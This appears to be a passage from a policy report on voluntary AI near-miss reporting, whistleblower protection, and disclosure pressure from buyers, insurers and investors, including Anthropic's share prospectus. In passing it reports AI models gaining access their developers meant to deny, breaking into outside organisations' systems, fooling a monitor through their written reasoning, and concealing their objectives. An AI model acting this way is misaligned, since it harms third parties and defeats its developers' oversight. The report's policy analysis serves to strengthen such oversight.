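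4. **Protection.** If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, the pilot can produce the stamped receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence.
5. **Publication.** NASA alerts the people who can fix urgent hazards, publishes a monthly newsletter and lets anyone search the database.

The protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot files within 10 days of it or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The system excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes any report of one to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

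NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. In 1994 the FAA made other aircraft keep further behind the Boeing 757, based partly on pilots' reports of violent turbulence in its wake. By then, two crashes caused by that turbulence had killed 13 people, so a good reporting system does not guarantee a quick response. The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report, so it cannot show how common a problem is.

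This voluntary system supplements mandatory accident reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, of any accident that involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. They must also report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The Board can compel witnesses to give evidence, and it publishes its findings. NASA's system collects reports of less serious events, which are much more common, and has never had to substitute for mandatory reporting.

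### What an AI version would need

Participants would first need to know what counts as a near miss. It could be defined as a case in which a model gained access, permissions or a means of communication that its developer meant to deny it. This covers what OpenAI's team saw in May and all four of Anthropic's cases, even though a person left the connection open. But it doesn't cover the UK AISI incident, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The definition also has to include cases in which a model acts against people or systems unrelated to its task.

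Accident reporting should exclude AI escapes inside a sealed test designed to provoke them, although a summary of those would still be useful. The volume of reports could be manageable, since NASA's analysts screen about 100,000 aviation reports a year.

A developer cannot report an event it does not notice, however well reportable events are defined. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack through the code library, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as a simulation. To catch such events later, developers would have to keep records and search them again as their monitors improved.

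The reports should go to an organisation that understands AI but cannot punish developers. CAISI has some of the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic in June. METR has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is small and depends on companies for access. Congress could give the job to a national laboratory or a new research office, and bar other agencies from demanding the names.

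Companies would also need a safe harbour for what they reported. Copying the FAA's terms would cause a problem, because they exclude crimes and a break-in may count as one. Unless the law specified how to treat a break-in that no employee intended, companies might get no protection for the events regulators most want to hear about.

The promise should not cover deliberate misconduct or serious harm. It should also expire for a company that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it. A regulator cannot waive other people's rights, so a hospital could still sue a company that hacked it. Congress could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove their case from other sources.

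### Protecting employees who report

Much of aviation's reporting system depends on individuals, who can file a report without asking their employer. An AI company's engineers may also know about a near miss before its executives do. If someone on the OpenAI team that saw the warning signs in late May had filed a report within 10 days, an outside analyst would have had it about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The analyst could then have called OpenAI's security leaders, who had not connected the warning signs, though the call might not have prevented the attack.

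NASA's receipt protects pilots from the FAA but not from their airlines. AI engineers have more to fear from their employers than from regulators, because employers can fire or sue them for breaking confidentiality agreements. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

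California's law now gives some of this protection. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the main protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains ordinary servers might be the first to see a model escape and still not be covered. A puzzling near miss also might not count as a specific and substantial danger.

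An AI reporting system would work better if it protected every employee and contractor who reported in good faith, even those who turned out to be wrong. It would also have to override confidentiality agreements for reports to the neutral recipient. Employees could then describe what a model did without first proving that their employer had broken the law.

### Anonymity among a handful of companies

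The most obvious objection is that nobody can keep a developer anonymous among half a dozen frontier companies the way NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands. Suppose a published report described agents exchanging messages through a software server. If six companies ran such tests and only two used that server, a competitor would have an even chance of guessing which company the report described. Employees are at risk too, because a company may be able to work out which member of a five-person team wrote a report. Kolt and colleagues' proposal for anonymous reports between developers had the same weakness.

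The recipient could reduce the risk by publishing patterns instead of cases, or by waiting until several companies had reported something similar. Starting in 2027, California plans to publish a yearly summary of mandatory reports that combines incidents and leaves out names. But a year is a long time to wait for a warning when developers replace their best models every few months, and a summary of two or three incidents may still identify the company. The recipient could send an urgent warning privately to developers with the same weakness and release the full report later.

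A better reply is that anonymity matters less when people who report are well protected from punishment. American aviation has a second voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the people who review a report may know who wrote it. The airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union review reports together and decide how to fix the problem, and the FAA generally does not punish employees whose reports meet the programme's conditions. Airlines and their staff take part because they know in advance how the FAA will treat what they reveal. AI developers could accept similar terms, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already published accounts, under their own names, of events much worse than a near miss. Anonymity would still matter to employees, because a government promise cannot stop a manager from quietly passing them over for promotion.

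## Pressure from buyers, insurers and investors

A safe harbour makes it less risky for a company to admit a mistake. Buyers, insurers and investors can press a company to disclose, without any new law, by withholding their money until it answers their questions. But they ask for their own purposes, and a regulator benefits only if the answers reach it.

### What vendors tell public buyers

American cities, counties and states buy most of their AI systems from private companies, and often know little about what they have bought. In 2023 some of them formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a fact sheet for vendors to fill in, with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 600 public bodies now belong to the coalition. Vendors that want to join must complete the fact sheet, and the coalition keeps a public registry of the results.

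*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether officials could judge a product from these fact sheets. The researchers collected 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, and two of them scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3. They also interviewed nine people at vendors and ten at public agencies.

The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. The numbers that did appear were hard to use. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy in internal testing, which means little to an official who does not know what the test contained. No vendor reported results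 on a publicly available dataset, so officials could not compare products. When asked about performance, a different vendor said that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70% to 90%, but a buyer would also want to know how often the reports were wrong.

Many vendors treated the form as advertising. They also expected competitors to read their answers, either in the registry or through a public records request, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and did not know how the developer had trained them. A buyer cannot tell from a blank box whether the vendor withheld the information or never had it.

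The coalition mostly checks whether fact sheets are complete, and Kuehnert and colleagues advise it not to certify products based on them alone. They found the fact sheets more useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, a city can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. One official said a vendor had answered frankly because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence of the fact sheets' faults. It comes from interviews, in a study done in partnership with the coalition's leaders, and nobody measured whether the follow-up questions produced better answers.

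### Customers with less leverage

The vendors in the study had at most 200 employees, and one of them valued "any exposure, especially for small companies". A frontier developer has much less to lose by disappointing a city. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About 250 of its customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year. At the third quarter's rate, a customer paying $10 million a year provides about one dollar in 6,800 of Anthropic's revenue. Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, so they do not seem to have been withholding business until they got better answers.

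A dissatisfied customer has few other suppliers to choose from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

Some findings from the fact sheets probably carry over. Frontier developers have the same worries about competitors and the same temptation to advertise, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index also found them more willing to report capabilities than risks. But they cannot claim not to know how they trained their own models. Cities could therefore send OpenAI a single set of questions and use the answers for every vendor that builds on its models. Several people in the study suggested something similar, with standard entries for the most common models.

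The federal government has far more purchasing power than a city, but in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon used that power to seek fewer restrictions on Claude rather than more information about safety. Anthropic has since warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

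A regulator can read any fact sheet in the public registry, but it will usually not see what a bank or hospital learns from a developer before signing a contract, because those talks are normally confidential. Customers also mostly ask about the product they are buying, so even a demanding one may never ask about internal models.

### What an insurer could find out

An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to investigate, because it has agreed to pay for the client's accidents. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues described how insurers could cover AI agents. Trout's co-authors include people from insurance companies, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

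Insurers usually set prices by looking at past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows about 500-fold in three years, so a three-year-old claim concerns a very different product. Insurers would have to examine the systems themselves, and could ask for information at each stage of a policy:

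1. **Application.** The insurer asks what safeguards the system has, how the client governs its use of AI, and which standards an auditor has checked it against. A client that lies about something important risks losing its cover.
2. **Testing.** The insurer tests the system or requires the client to do so. This can include red-teaming and "chaos testing", which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest copes.
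3. **Pricing.** Better test scores and stronger safeguards earn a lower premium.
4. **Monitoring.** The insurer asks for regular new tests, and may arrange with the model's developer to check that the client's controls are still working.
5. **Claims.** After a serious accident, the client has to supply a structured technical report on the cause before the insurer settles.

An insurer, unlike UK AISI, can charge clients more if they refuse testing. Suppose a good system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and a bad one has a 4% chance. The expected annual losses are $1 million and $2 million. If the insurer charges every client that refuses testing as though its system were bad, a client with a good system saves about $1 million a year by agreeing to be tested. The clients that still refuse will then mostly have bad systems, as the theory of unravelling predicts.

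Few insurers work this way yet. Most of the risk from agents sits in "silent coverage", the industry's term for existing policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but they suggest that many underwriters have not asked their clients how they manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues believe that if insurers co-operate, they could offer explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars per client by 2030.

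### Why insurers may keep accidents quiet

Insurers have little reason to pass on what they learn. An insurer that covers a client against lawsuits benefits, as the client does, if the victim never finds out what happened. After a data breach, for example, lawyers can run the investigation so that legal privilege protects its findings and a court cannot easily order the client to hand them over.

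Trout and colleagues concede that companies are unlikely to report near misses voluntarily when doing so would harm the company, and they give evidence that insurers have helped clients hide such events. They advocate insurance and want insurers to build a shared database of incidents, but they do not rely on it for the worst cases. They want governments to legally require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, which regulators most need to know about. They also ask governments to set up a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for pilots.

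Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled insurers' records of malpractice claims, turned them into advice for doctors and helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths. Doctors and insurers had less to fear from sharing these files because the claims were already closed. AI insurers could also pool closed claims, but a lawsuit can take years to finish, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

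Insurers also have no reason to ask about losses they will not cover. Trout and colleagues advise them, for now, to consider excluding losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the underlying model, because one fault could affect thousands of clients at once. This is sensible for insurers, but an insurer that covers a hospital's chatbot and excludes failures at OpenAI can ignore how OpenAI runs its safety tests.

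The same problem arises when insurers cover a developer directly. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a safeguard that cuts an accident's damage from $100 billion to $5 billion saves the insurer nothing. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The company's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

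For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, as nuclear operators do, and so would have a reason to inspect the other members. The members would still be competitors, though, and a regulator would see the inspection reports only if the law or the mutual's rules allowed it.

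### What companies must tell investors

A private company can negotiate what it tells its investors. If it wants to sell shares to the American public, it normally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describe the main risks to the business, and keep reporting while the shares trade. A company that chooses to list therefore takes on a legal duty to disclose. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements, so a claim in a filing is more credible than the same claim in a blog post.

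This duty does not guarantee candour about AI. A study of more than 7,800 American company filings that discuss AI found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. This suggests that a regulator searching company filings for the risks of AI would mostly find descriptions of its benefits. It does not show that frontier developers are hiding dangers, because a positive filing can be accurate and most American companies use AI rather than build it.

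The legal test is whether a fact is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If one of Anthropic's models caused $10 million of damage at a hospital, the damage would equal about 0.06% of the company's revenue for a single quarter. The news could matter to investors for reasons other than its size, but the company would have a respectable argument for leaving it out. Listed companies must also promptly report material cybersecurity incidents, but that rule mainly covers breaches of a company's own systems. It would probably not cover a model that broke into another organization's systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026.

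### Anthropic's filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic registered to sell shares, and it amended its filing three times before listing on Nasdaq in November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

The risk section of Anthropic's filing was unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. Length is a poor measure of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they weren't warned.

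Some of the warnings would interest a regulator anyway. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. It also said that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had demanded information from it.

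The most important disclosure came in the amendments. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's own progress. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect a year's progress that would once have taken two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing:

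- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **November 2:** It admitted that this had already occurred in the past, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 10:** It announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

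Securities law gives companies a reason to make changes like the one on November 2, because courts have found it misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has. Two days after the third version, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the November 9 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated only that it did not think that model had met the threshold. A regulator who read the model report but not the share prospectus would have missed the news. Anthropic was planning to publish more about acceleration, so it might have announced this without a share sale, but probably not that week.

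Investors still got a conclusion without most of the evidence. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen more, because Anthropic let it read the unredacted version of an August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97, and thought the public version understated it. Grossman's advice to give a vague claim its least flattering reading would have served readers well here. But METR could not publish everything it had seen, because Anthropic's redactions covered its forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

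Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. SEC staff can ask a company to explain or correct its filing, but they do not test its models.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had played down the danger of AI to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. News coverage gave the opposite impression. Both views have some basis, since the filing's warnings were extreme by Wall Street's standards but milder than those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

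Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Other developers may take this warning as a reason to speak less openly.

Public shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to reveal more, so their main option if they are unhappy is to sell. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board.

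### Harm to people outside the deal

In *AI Governance through Markets* (January 2025), Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin argue for relying more on these pressures. They discuss insurance, auditing, procurement and the checks investors make before investing. They argue that if AI companies disclosed their risks in a standard form, careless ones would pay more for insurance and capital and lose customers. They add that markets can act where legislators are deadlocked, but do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

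The main objection is that buyers and investors care about losses to themselves, and much of the harm from AI could fall on other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The safeguard is worth only $10 million a year to the developer and its investors, so they would reject it, even though it is worth another $200 million a year to everyone else, who have no say in the decision.

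The same gap affects what investors ask. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted Anthropic to disclose material safety incidents, but saw "rogue AI" more as an operational risk than as a science-fiction problem. The analyst listed lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending, slower launches and lost trust as possible consequences. Several of these arise only if courts or regulators respond to the harm, so investors have little reason to ask about harms that would bring no such response. Existing shareholders may even prefer that a danger to outsiders stay secret, since publicity could lead to regulation that lowers the share price.

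As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore approve the $40 million safeguard. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people harmed, can sue to enforce this duty.

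Liability law does more to close the gap. If the developer in the example had to pay for all $21 billion of damage, the safeguard would save it an expected $210 million a year, and its investors and insurers would want to know whether it had the safeguard. As with a warranty, liability works only up to the amount the developer and its insurers can pay. Victims must also discover who harmed them, and some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.
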